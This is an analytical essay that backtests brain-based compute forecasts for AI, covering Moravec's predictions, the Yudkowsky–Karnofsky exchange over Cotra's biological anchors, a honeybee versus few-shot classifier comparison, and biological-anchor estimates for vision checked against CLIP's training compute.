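| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Personal computer | 2028 to 2030 |
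| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |

Several supercomputers exceeded 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, earlier than Moravec had forecast. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech had one in 2004 made from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky dates this milestone to 2008, at least four years too late.

Moravec's 1988 forecast gave a later date than his forecasts of the 1970s, mostly because he had stopped expecting anyone to buy a large machine for AI. In an exchange about the 1998 paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, he said, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. AI companies later did something closer to this, with small teams using enormous machines.

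### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec also forecast intermediate stages by matching the growth of computing power to animal brains. The dates below come from *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), and the computing power figures come from the 1999 article.

| Stage | MIPS | Dates | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Simple chores, following a fixed program |
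| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in simulation before doing it |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reason about the world |

The lizard stage did not arrive on schedule. By 2010 people could buy robot vacuum cleaners, but not the robot Moravec had expected, which would also dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Lack of computing power wasn't the reason, because high-end desktop computers had already reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, and 5,000 MIPS was ordinary well before 2010. Moravec had warned in 1998 that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

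### Testing the estimate on vision

Moravec's stages are hard to score because nobody has defined what counts as a lizardlike mind. Image classification allows a better test because it has a measured human baseline, but it can only test forecasts of the compute needed to run a finished system.

Moravec estimates that the visual cortex has about ten billion neurons, a tenth of his figure for the brain. Taking a tenth of his whole-brain compute estimates gives the visual cortex 10¹³ operations per second using the 1998 estimate, or 10¹² using the 1988 one. Applying the retina's rate of ten instructions per neuron per second instead gives 10¹¹.

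The observed figure is for a classifier that processes ten images a second, as Moravec's retina does, with one instruction counted as one FLOP. AlexNet would need only 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but it was well short of human accuracy. ResNet-152, a Microsoft network from 2015, was among the first to beat the usual figure for human accuracy on ImageNet. It uses about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per pass over an image. To get its best score, Microsoft averaged its predictions over five sizes of each image, which multiplied the compute by about twenty, to roughly 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s at ten images a second. By 2019 a Google network, EfficientNet-B3, could beat the same human figure in one pass per image, using about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

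The errors, in orders of magnitude, are:

| Forecast for the visual cortex | Against ResNet-152 | Against EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, from brain volume | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| 10¹², from the 1988 estimate | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| 10¹¹, from the retina's rate per neuron | −1.7 | +0.4 |

Moravec's estimate was for very efficient programs, so EfficientNet-B3 is the fairer comparison. Against that model, his 1998 figure was too high by a factor of a few hundred, and his 1988 figure by a factor of about 25. That is fairly good for a method that started from edge detection and had no classifier to calibrate against.

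Some of the excess comes from comparing unequal tasks. EfficientNet-B3 processes about 90,000 points per image, and the retina processes about a million. Processing a million points would take EfficientNet-B3 about eleven times as much compute, which removes one order of magnitude from the error. The visual cortex also perceives depth and follows moving objects, while the classifier only labels what is in a still photograph. Joseph Carlsmith later tried to account for this mismatch more carefully in his estimates for the visual cortex.

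The largest omission is training. Moravec knew robots would need it, and suggested that factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and copy the results into each robot. But he didn't say how long training would take, so his forecast gives no total for training compute that can be tested.

The factor of 1,000 would have been ample for training AlexNet. That training took about as much computation as running the model at ten images a second for a year, which a machine 1,000 times faster would finish in about nine hours. But training Llama 2-70B took as much computation as running it at ten tokens a second for 19,000 years, so the faster machine would need 19 years. A forecast of the compute needed to run a system is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to train it.

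### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky argues that even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would not have been enough to predict when AI would arrive. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two factors.

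Yudkowsky also expects machines to need less computation than the brain. A neuron rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can do the same steps one after another, but neurons are too slow to reproduce a long sequence of fast steps. Yudkowsky also doubts that the brain's software is even 1% efficient, because evolution produced general intelligence recently. He draws an analogy with electrical power: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

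EfficientNet-B3 needed less computation than any of the three forecasts in the table predicted, which supports Yudkowsky on the direction of the error. But the brain was a much better guide in this test than the analogy with watts would suggest. Karnofsky answers that he would also take power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily with it and insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting those conditions.

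Karnofsky's main reply is that Cotra's report makes a different kind of argument from Moravec's. It estimates the cost of training a transformative model by one method, without assuming that anyone will use that method. If the method would work, then by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have built such a model that way or by a cheaper method. The estimate is therefore a soft upper bound. Moravec's estimate can't be such a bound, because a computer as fast as a brain is useless without a program, and he left out the cost of finding one.

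Karnofsky had already defended this reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. Cotra's own reading was less modest. She thought some considerations made the estimates too late and others too early, and preferred to treat the result as a rough central estimate.

Yudkowsky replies that the upper bound holds only if the compute-intensive route works. He expected a GPT-type network scaled up to brain size to mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. So far, Karnofsky's view has held up better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's report was right about scaling and that most of the challenges to its assumptions failed, although its date in the 2050s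 no longer seems plausible. A date that proves too late is a serious error if it was meant as a central estimate, but it can still be correct as an upper bound.

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply extended the objection, arguing that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that we can infer little about how much computation one needs from how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that one process can differ greatly from another and still need no more computation.

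They also disagree about Moravec's record. Yudkowsky treats the 1988 forecast as a plain failure and a warning about Cotra's. Karnofsky, who expected transformative AI around 2060, thought that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988, when most people did not think such AI was close. The date Moravec actually forecast, 2028, helps Karnofsky's case because it has not passed yet and falls near the early end of the range that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for current forecasts, the late 2020s to the 2040s. But if it turns out to be right, that will be partly luck, because Moravec did not estimate the compute needed for training.

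## Honeybees and image classifiers

Moravec compared machines with part of an eye. Machines can also be compared with a whole honeybee, because its brain has only about a million neurons and biologists have spent decades studying what bees can see and learn. Cotra's 2020 report claimed that computer vision models with roughly a bee's computing power are about as good as bees at visual tasks, and used this as evidence that brains are a fair guide to how much compute machines need.

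In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim on one task that both bees and neural networks had attempted. Shor found that their accuracy was broadly similar, but the bees used about 1,000 times as much computation as the networks.

### Learning a category from one example

The task is few-shot image classification. An ordinary classifier learns each category from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures. In a few-shot test, the classifier gets only a handful of labelled pictures from categories it was not trained on, then labels a new picture. "Five-way one-shot" means five categories with one labelled example each, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

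Shor chose this task partly because it is a small-scale version of learning a new skill, which Cotra expects a transformative model to do well. Many other tasks would be uninformative for forecasting. A person adding two numbers uses quadrillions of times as much computation as a desktop computer, because the brain did not evolve to do arithmetic. At tasks an animal did evolve to do, it may have inherited much of its ability. Shor thought that sorting photographs fell somewhere between these extremes, but admitted that the theoretical case for it was not very strong, and chose it mainly because researchers had already run similar tests on bees and on networks.

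### The bees

The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and three colleagues in Australia, who built a maze with three chambers. A bee left the first chamber through a hole in a sample picture. From the second chamber, it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall. It then flew into the third chamber and landed on a tube in the middle of one of the four pictures. Only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water.

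The four pictures were always a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They did just as well with two sets of pictures they had never seen.

In the hardest tests, the correct picture was a different one from the same category as the sample, so a bee that had just flown through a picture of one landscape had to choose a picture of another. The bees were right about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to match by category. This task is four-way one-shot classification, where the sample is the picture to be labelled and the other four pictures are the examples.

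Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they were not smelling the sugar.
- They could match colour pictures to grey versions, so they did not depend on colour.
- In a separate maze, they learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they were not grouping pictures merely because they couldn't see the difference.

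Oddly, the bees did no better at matching identical pictures than at matching categories. Shor attributed this to their eyesight. A bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels, and Shor estimated that each picture, seen from the second chamber, covered only about 20 by 20 of those pixels, too few to show a landscape as more than a few coloured blocks.

### The matched network

For the machine side of the comparison, Shor looked for a test with similarly small pictures and chose CIFAR-FS, which has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. In *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 80 of the categories and tested it on the other 20. The network converts each picture into a long list of numbers. For each test, a simple classifier uses the labelled examples to divide the space of possible lists into five regions,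 then gives each new picture the label of the region its list falls in. With one example per category, this method was right 72.8% of the time.

The bees had four options and the network had five, so to compare their scores, Shor treated a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one per category, all with the same error rate. On that assumption, a score of 60% with four options is equivalent to about 55% with five. The networks in the public ranking Shor consulted scored from about 70% to 90%, and Shor picked the lowest-scoring one as the closest match to the bees. The bees may also have had the harder pictures, since two of their four categories were flowers.

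### The two compute estimates

Shor's figures for each neuron and synapse come from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith estimated them for people, and Shor assumed that bee neurons work in much the same way. The calculation has four steps:

1. Synapses: 10⁹ synapses × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP per signal = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. Neurons: 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s each, for working out when to fire = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
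3. Share of the brain: the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and a third of it is about 4 × 10⁹. The third is for the mushroom bodies, which Shor understood to do most of the bee's visual processing and learning.
4. Time: 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice.

The five seconds is Shor's guess at how long a bee took to choose a picture. In each ten-minute test, about ten bees made two visits each, or one visit every 30 seconds, and Shor assumed that the choice took only a small part of that time.

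To estimate the network's compute, Shor started from ResNet-18, a common classifier that uses about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP on a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee and colleagues' network has 12 layers instead of 18 and takes smaller pictures. Scaling down for both differences gave about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the figure for the bee.

### What the factor of 1,000 depends on

Shor's estimate for the network was much too low. Shor acknowledged that counting operations from the network's description would be more accurate than scaling from another design. In *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024) count 525 million multiply-adds, or 1.05 × 10⁹ FLOP, for this type of network on a 32-by-32 picture. Scaling down a figure for larger pictures from *NTK-Guided Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2024) gives almost the same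 number. Shor's method gave too low a figure because Lee and colleagues' network has wider layers than ResNet-18 and does much more of its computation before shrinking the picture. By the corrected count, the bees used only about 20 times as much computation as the network.

But that network was also much more accurate than the bees, so a smaller one would be a fairer match. Lee and colleagues' results include an older four-layer design, called a prototypical network, that scored 55.5%. In its usual layout, such a network needs about 1.4 × 10⁷ multiply-adds per picture, or 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP. The gap is then about 700. Shor's figure of 2 × 10⁷ was roughly right for a network as accurate as the bees because two errors almost cancelled.

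The two estimates also cover different amounts of work. In five seconds a bee looks at the sample and four other pictures, while the estimate for the network covers one picture. Counting the small network's compute for all five pictures reduces the gap from a factor of 700 to about 140.

The bee's side of the comparison is even less certain. The table below varies Shor's assumptions one at a time.

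| Assumption | Shor's value | Alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per neuron and synapse | Middle of Carlsmith's ranges | Bottom of the ranges | 17 |
| | | Top of the ranges | 90,000 |
| Share of the brain | One third | All of it | 3,000 |
| Time per choice | 5 seconds | 1 second | 200 |
| Network's compute per picture | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP | 1.05 × 10⁹ FLOP, same network | 20 |
| Network | 12 layers, 72.8% correct | 4 layers, 55.5% correct | 700 |
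| Pictures the network processes | 1 | 5 | 200 |

The largest uncertainty is the computation per neuron. Three-quarters of Shor's total for the bee comes from the 10,000 FLOP/s allowed for computing when each neuron fires, and Carlsmith's range for that number is 100 to 1,000,000.

Later work on bees bears on three of the other assumptions. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025) simulates a bee brain learning to recognise patterns as the bee flies past them. In this model, the optic lobes behind the eyes extract the visual features, and the mushroom bodies only learn which of them to favour. If real bees work the same way, Shor's third of the brain leaves out much of the visual processing. But recognition may need only a tiny circuit. The simulated bee could tell simple patterns and faces apart at better than chance with only 36 neurons carrying signals from the optic lobes to the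 mushroom bodies. Unlike real bees, it could not learn patterns that differ only in how their parts are arranged, so 36 is probably too few for everything a bee recognises.

The simulation also casts doubt on the 20-by-20-pixel estimate. The simulated bee was right at least 96% of the time when it scanned part of a simple pattern from two centimetres away, but it failed from more than ten centimetres. Real bumblebees also fly up close to a pattern before deciding. Zhang and colleagues recorded where each bee landed in the third chamber, so their bees could have taken a closer look after leaving the second. If they did, they saw more detail than Shor assumed, and the matched network should have been given larger pictures. Doubling a picture's width and height roughly quadruples a network's compute.

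*How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) found that when honeybees trained to choose between coloured discs accepted a disc quickly, they were more likely to be correct than when they accepted slowly. A bee that takes five seconds to choose has therefore not necessarily done five seconds of useful computation, so Shor's estimate may be too high.

### The effect on Cotra's forecast

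Taken literally, Shor's result implies that a transformative model would need about a thousandth of the human brain's computation. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a transformative model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴. Cotra's central estimate for such a model was 10¹⁶. When Shor put the lower range into Cotra's forecasting model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

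Fifteen years is a large shift for a factor of 1,000. It corresponds to about six orders of magnitude of training compute at Cotra's assumed rates of progress in algorithms, chip prices and spending. The shift is this large because Cotra had allowed a machine ten times the brain's computation, so replacing that with a thousandth of the brain's computation is a change of four orders of magnitude, which lowers training compute by about seven orders of magnitude in the neural-network anchors.

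Shor advised against moving the date that far, because the estimates were so uncertain, and tentatively suggested 2045. Shor also thought the study gave some support to biological anchors as a method. A gap of three orders of magnitude is not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates, and it could have been far worse.

### A specialist against an all-purpose brain

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the study for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison favoured the network. The network's designers trained it for one task, while evolution shaped the bee for many, so the network should be more efficient at its one task even if brains and machines are equally good designs. Shah gave three ways this could affect the result:

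- Bees also use their eyes to judge depth and detect movement, and the network only needs features that help it sort pictures.
- Bees can probably classify a wider variety of images, such as stylised drawings.
- A bee that knows the right answer may sometimes want to do something else. Bees might be able to classify with 90% accuracy and still fly to the correct picture only 60% of the time.

A commenter doubted the second point because they thought bees had narrow abilities and were bad at abstract shapes. Shor agreed with Shah, citing experiments in which bees learned to sort abstract figures by whether they were symmetrical, with about 85% accuracy.

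Either distraction or poor eyesight would explain why the bees were no better at matching identical pictures than at matching categories, and the experiment does not show which was responsible. If the bees saw badly, small pictures are a fair test for the network. If they were distracted, they were capable of more than 60% accuracy, and the fair match would be a more accurate network, which would probably use more compute.

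Shor agreed that the bee's other abilities were probably the largest source of bias but did not know how to correct for them. One possible correction starts from Carlsmith's guess that people use 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. If bees use the same share of their mushroom bodies, the gap of 1,000 falls to between 3 and 100.

Shah's own correction applied to the forecast. A transformative model might also be a specialist, and so need less computation than a human brain. But Shah expected transformative work to require a fairly broad understanding of the world, so specializing would save much less computation than it does in sorting small photographs. As a rough guess, Shah divided the factor of 1,000 by 50, so that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's computation. That also put the median at about 2045.

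Shah applied a 50-fold cut to Shor's original figure. Applying the same cut to the 140-fold gap for the small network would leave a transformative model needing about a third of the brain's computation, only about one and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's assumption. The 50-fold cut is a guess, and the uncertainty in the bee estimate is larger than the remaining difference. On these numbers, Cotra's claim about bees looks roughly right, and I see little reason to change the forecast.

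### Why the comparison says little about training

All of these figures are for inference, so in Cotra's formula they bear directly only on F, the computation a model performs per second. They don't test the horizon length or how much data a network needs.

The published details allow a rough estimate of the compute used in training. Lee and colleagues trained their network for 21 epochs of 1,000 practice tests, with 55 pictures in each test, or about 1.2 million pictures in total. If training on each picture takes three times the compute of a forward pass, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. By Shor's estimate, a whole bee brain performs that much computation in a little over three days.

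The two totals measure different kinds of learning, although they look surprisingly close because the bees in the maze began their tests on the third day of training. The network started from random numbers and trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs, whereas the bees started with a working visual system and needed about 80 rewarded visits to learn the maze's rule. Shor suggested that a bee's lifetime learning is more like what a trained language model such as GPT-3 picks up from examples in its prompt. On that view, the evolution of the bee's brain is the counterpart to training, and Shor did not estimate how much computation that took.

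## Biological anchors applied to primate and human vision

The bee comparison covers only the compute needed to run a network. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that Cotra's anchors, when applied to vision, give training compute estimates orders of magnitude above what successful networks used. Cannell preferred a simpler model, also based on the brain.

### Cannell's model

In this model, the capability of a brain or a network depends mainly on one quantity:

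P = C × T

C is the number of operations per cycle, and T is the number of cycles spent learning. P is the training compute for a network, or all the computation the brain performs from birth to maturity for an animal. Cannell leaves out evolution, arguing that a genome holds only enough information to specify a tiny brain. The model has no horizon length and no learning curve.

Cannell treats P as a limit on capability, since compute can be wasted. The largest entry in Cannell's table is about five years of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which taught the machines nothing. The entries that matter for vision are much smaller:

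| System | P, in operations | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 10¹⁷ | Everything a bee does |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Classifies photographs, less well than people |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10²¹ | Classifies many kinds of image |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | Primate vision |

AlexNet's figure agrees with the two estimates worked out earlier from its published details.

Cannell derives the monkey's figure from the human brain, which he takes to have 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, for roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. An ordinary network does arithmetic on every connection at every step, whether or not the connection is active, so Cannell multiplies by 100 to get an equivalent of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Over 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁵ FLOP. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human brain and matures ten times faster, and visual cortex makes up about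 10% of the monkey's brain. These factors reduce the total by 10⁴, to 10²¹ FLOP. With Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, the result would be 10²⁰ FLOP.

CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in January 2021, was trained on 400 million images paired with text, each seen 32 times. Cannell assumes 10¹¹ FLOP per image, which gives about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP (400 million × 32 × 10¹¹) for the forward passes alone. The full training takes about three times as much, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

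Epoch AI's database gives a higher figure, about 10²² FLOP. The hardware supports this figure, because OpenAI trained the network for 12 days on 256 chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, which comes to 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation. Cannell's figure is therefore about ten times too low. That error is tolerable in a table whose brain estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but a backtest should use 10²².

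Cannell's model is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor before Cotra adjusted it upward, though Cannell's figure for a human lifetime, 10²⁵ FLOP, is ten times Cotra's. Cotra gave the anchor little weight, while Cannell based a whole forecast on it, which gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

### Ranking CLIP between a monkey and a person

Cannell ranks CLIP between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human, and expects little controversy about the ranking. He concedes that although networks passed the usual human score on ImageNet around 2015, later tests showed that they relied on brittle features and made simple mistakes. Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power cites a 40 to 45% drop in performance when networks were tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to test them on real-world examples. A larger network,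 BiT-L, recovered much of the loss and got 80% right within five guesses.

Cannell thinks CLIP went further in the same direction. It was trained on over 300 times as many images as AlexNet, and Cannell judges that models like it match or beat people on a wide range of classification tasks, including some with few or no labelled examples. Cannell estimates that classification uses perhaps 10% of the neurons devoted to vision, and progress on the other visual tasks seems to follow progress on classification.

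Cannell also argues that these networks compute much the same things as the visual cortex. The relevant part of the cortex is the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from V1, which responds to simple features like edges, to the inferior temporal cortex, where some groups of neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Kar and DiCarlo (2023) recall that in 2012 no model could take in an image, recognise the object and also reproduce the ventral stream's intermediate steps.

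Networks trained to classify photographs can partly predict how neurons in the primate visual system fire. According to Carlsmith's survey, one such network explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in monkey V1, compared with 49.8% for a network trained directly on the neural recordings. In the inferior temporal cortex, a classifier had explained about half by 2014.

The V1 result covers only explainable variation, the part the image accounts for. That part exceeded 15% in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded, and it averaged 28% in those. The network predicted half of that 28% in half of the neurons, or about 7% of the variation overall, so most of V1's activity had little to do with the image, or at least not in a way the network could predict.

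A correlation between activity in a layer of the network and activity in an area of the brain doesn't prove that the two do the same job. A stricter test would replace the layer's activity with recorded brain activity and see whether the network still named the object. Better classifiers have generally been better at predicting neural activity, but Carlsmith reports that this relationship weakens among the best ones.

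The neural evidence makes it plausible that networks and brains solve the problem in similar ways, but it doesn't show where CLIP would rank on a scale from monkeys to people. Direct comparisons between networks and people have mixed results. In a 2018 experiment that Carlsmith cites, people and networks identified objects shown for a fifth of a second. The networks were more than five percentage points better on ordinary images, but people were generally better on altered ones. Cannell offers no similar test of monkeys. CLIP can name more things than an owl monkey can, but the monkey also uses its vision to judge distances.

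### Estimates that start from a classifier

Researchers can also use a classifier to estimate the brain's computing power. In what Carlsmith calls the functional method, they find a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, take the amount of computation the machine uses, and scale it up to the whole brain.

Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little computation. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image and gets about 95% of ImageNet photographs right within five guesses. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed.

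The first adjustment is for the share of the visual cortex that does this kind of work. Carlsmith uses 10% at the high end, 1% in the middle, and about 0.3% (1% of V1) at the low end. The second is for how much more computation a classifier would need to be fully human-level. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the network takes in about 150,000 numbers, which suggests a factor of ten. BiT-L, which performs better on unfamiliar photographs, uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith's highest factor, 1,000, came "out of thin air".

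| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Extra computation | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10× | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100× | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000× | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, 10¹⁰ × 100 gives 10¹² FLOP/s for 1% of the visual cortex, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for all of it. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so dividing 10¹⁴ by that share gives the range for the whole brain.

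Carlsmith trusts these numbers less than estimates from counting synapses, and doubts that the share is a meaningful quantity. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does more than classify images. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. Carlsmith takes the method as only weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low for the brain.

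*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same idea to training as well. It matches V1 with CoAtNet-7, a Google classifier with 2.5 billion parameters that uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image and took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the essay multiplies by 307:

- Running: 307 × 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP × 10 images per second ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
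- Training: 307 × 2 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread over 18 years, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. (The essay prints 5 × 10¹⁶, about half of what its own inputs give.)

The essay calls these figures "pretty low" compared with Cotra's, but its figure for running the model, 8 × 10¹⁵, is close to the 10¹⁶ that Cotra assumed. The training total is far below Cotra's 10³¹ for the short-horizon anchor, partly because of how the essay scales up. In Cotra's neural-network anchors, a larger model also needs more data, so training compute would grow by a factor of 307^1.8, or about 30,000, to a total of 6 × 10²⁷.

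The essay nearly went unpublished because its author realised, after collecting most of the numbers, that CoAtNet-7 doesn't do everything the visual cortex does. The eye has 120 million rods, while the network's input is a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also combines separate glances into one scene, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and tracks changes over time. Some of that happens outside V1, but the match is still far from exact.

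### Scaling the anchors to vision

Both estimates go from the machine to the brain, but a backtest of Cotra's method has to start with the brain and produce a forecast for the machine. In 2022 the replier asked Cannell to work out the maths for vision and thought it deserved its own post. In response, Cannell added evidence that networks match the visual cortex but did not add the calculation, and nobody seems to have published it since. The calculation here is an original illustration that uses Cotra's numbers.

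The observed figure is CLIP's 10²² FLOP. CLIP came out about four months after Cotra's report, so it used roughly the methods the forecast assumes, and the result needs no correction for algorithmic progress.

The visual cortex is assumed to be 10% of the brain, which is the top of Carlsmith's range and the figure Cannell uses. For classification, a reasonable middle value is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.1% of the whole brain.

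For the lifetime anchor, a thousandth of Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP is 10²¹. With the upward adjustment of 1,000, it is 10²⁴.

The neural-network anchor uses the formula F × H × K × P^0.8, in which P now stands for the number of parameters:

1. Computation: Cotra's model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so F = 10¹³.
2. Parameters: Cotra's model has 3 × 10¹⁴, so P = 3 × 10¹¹.
3. Data: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹¹)^0.8 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹² data points.
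4. Horizon: one second, the shortest that Cotra allowed.
5. Total: 10¹³ × 1 × 2.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table repeats this for the other shares, with the error in orders of magnitude after each forecast.

| Part of the brain | Lifetime, unadjusted | Lifetime, adjusted | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole visual cortex | 10²³ (+1.0) | 10²⁶ (+4.0) | 1.0 × 10²⁹ (+7.0) |
| 10% of it | 10²² (0.0) | 10²⁵ (+3.0) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ (+5.2) |
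| 1% of it | 10²¹ (−1.0) | 10²⁴ (+2.0) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ (+3.4) |
| 0.3% of it | 3 × 10²⁰ (−1.5) | 3 × 10²³ (+1.5) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ (+2.5) |

The unadjusted lifetime anchor comes within one and a half orders of magnitude of CLIP in every row. The neural-network anchor is too high by at least two and a half orders of magnitude, and the adjusted lifetime anchor falls between the two. Cannell was therefore right about the anchors as Cotra used them. The unadjusted lifetime anchor comes close partly because it is almost the same as Cannell's model.

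For monkeys, the neural-network forecast happens to match the one in the 1% row, because an owl monkey's whole visual cortex is also about a thousandth of a human brain. The lifetime anchor gives a lower forecast because the monkey grows up in a tenth of the time. It predicts 10²⁰ FLOP unadjusted and 10²³ FLOP adjusted, for errors of −2 and +1 orders of magnitude. If CLIP's vision is better than an owl monkey's, the neural-network anchor was too high for primate vision by more than three orders of magnitude.

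CoAtNet-7 gives a similar result. For V1, at 0.3% of the brain, the unadjusted lifetime anchor is 1.8 orders of magnitude too low and the neural-network anchor is 3.0 orders of magnitude too high.

### Why the two anchors disagree

Nearly all of the neural-network anchor's overestimate comes from its data requirement. If the horizon is set at a tenth of a second, the time a person needs to recognise an image, the anchor requires 10¹² FLOP per image, close to the figure of about 8 × 10¹¹ for CLIP's training. But it also requires 2.6 × 10¹² images, 200 times the 1.3 × 10¹⁰ that CLIP trained on, counting repeats.

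The formula gives such a large number of images because it assumes so many parameters. According to a footnote in Cotra's report, networks that perform more than 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass are usually pure image processors. Cotra left them out of the ratio of computation to parameters because they seemed less representative of a transformative model. Image networks reuse the same parameters on every patch of the picture. CoAtNet-7 performs about 1,000 FLOP per parameter per pass, or 10,000 per second at ten images a second.

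With that ratio, a model performing 10¹³ FLOP/s has 10⁹ parameters and needs 2.7 × 10¹⁰ training images. At a tenth of a second per image, training takes 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than three times CLIP's figure. This shows that Cotra's learning curve can fit vision reasonably well and that the general-purpose ratio caused most of the error, but it isn't a successful prediction if the tester chose the ratio after seeing the answer.

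The lifetime anchor's adjustment, a factor of 1,000, has a similar problem. One reason for it was that networks needed more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. But CLIP needed only about one lifetime's worth of images. A person who takes in ten images a second for 10⁹ seconds sees 10¹⁰ images, almost the same number as CLIP. The two sets are very different, because most of what a person sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier, and CLIP's images came with text describing them. Still, the number of images doesn't justify multiplying by 1,000 for vision.

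### How much the assumptions matter

The next table starts from the 1% row and changes one assumption at a time. The adjusted lifetime anchor is always three orders of magnitude above the unadjusted one.

| Change | Lifetime, unadjusted | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | +3.4 |
| Visual cortex is 1% of the brain | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| Brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| Brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | +1.0 | +7.0 |
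| Horizon of 0.1 seconds | no effect | +2.4 |
| Horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's short-horizon median | no effect | +4.9 |
| CoAtNet-7's ratio of computation to parameters | no effect | +1.4 |
| CLIP's compute is 10²¹, as in Cannell's table | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Milestone is ResNet-152, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | +2.0 | +6.4 |

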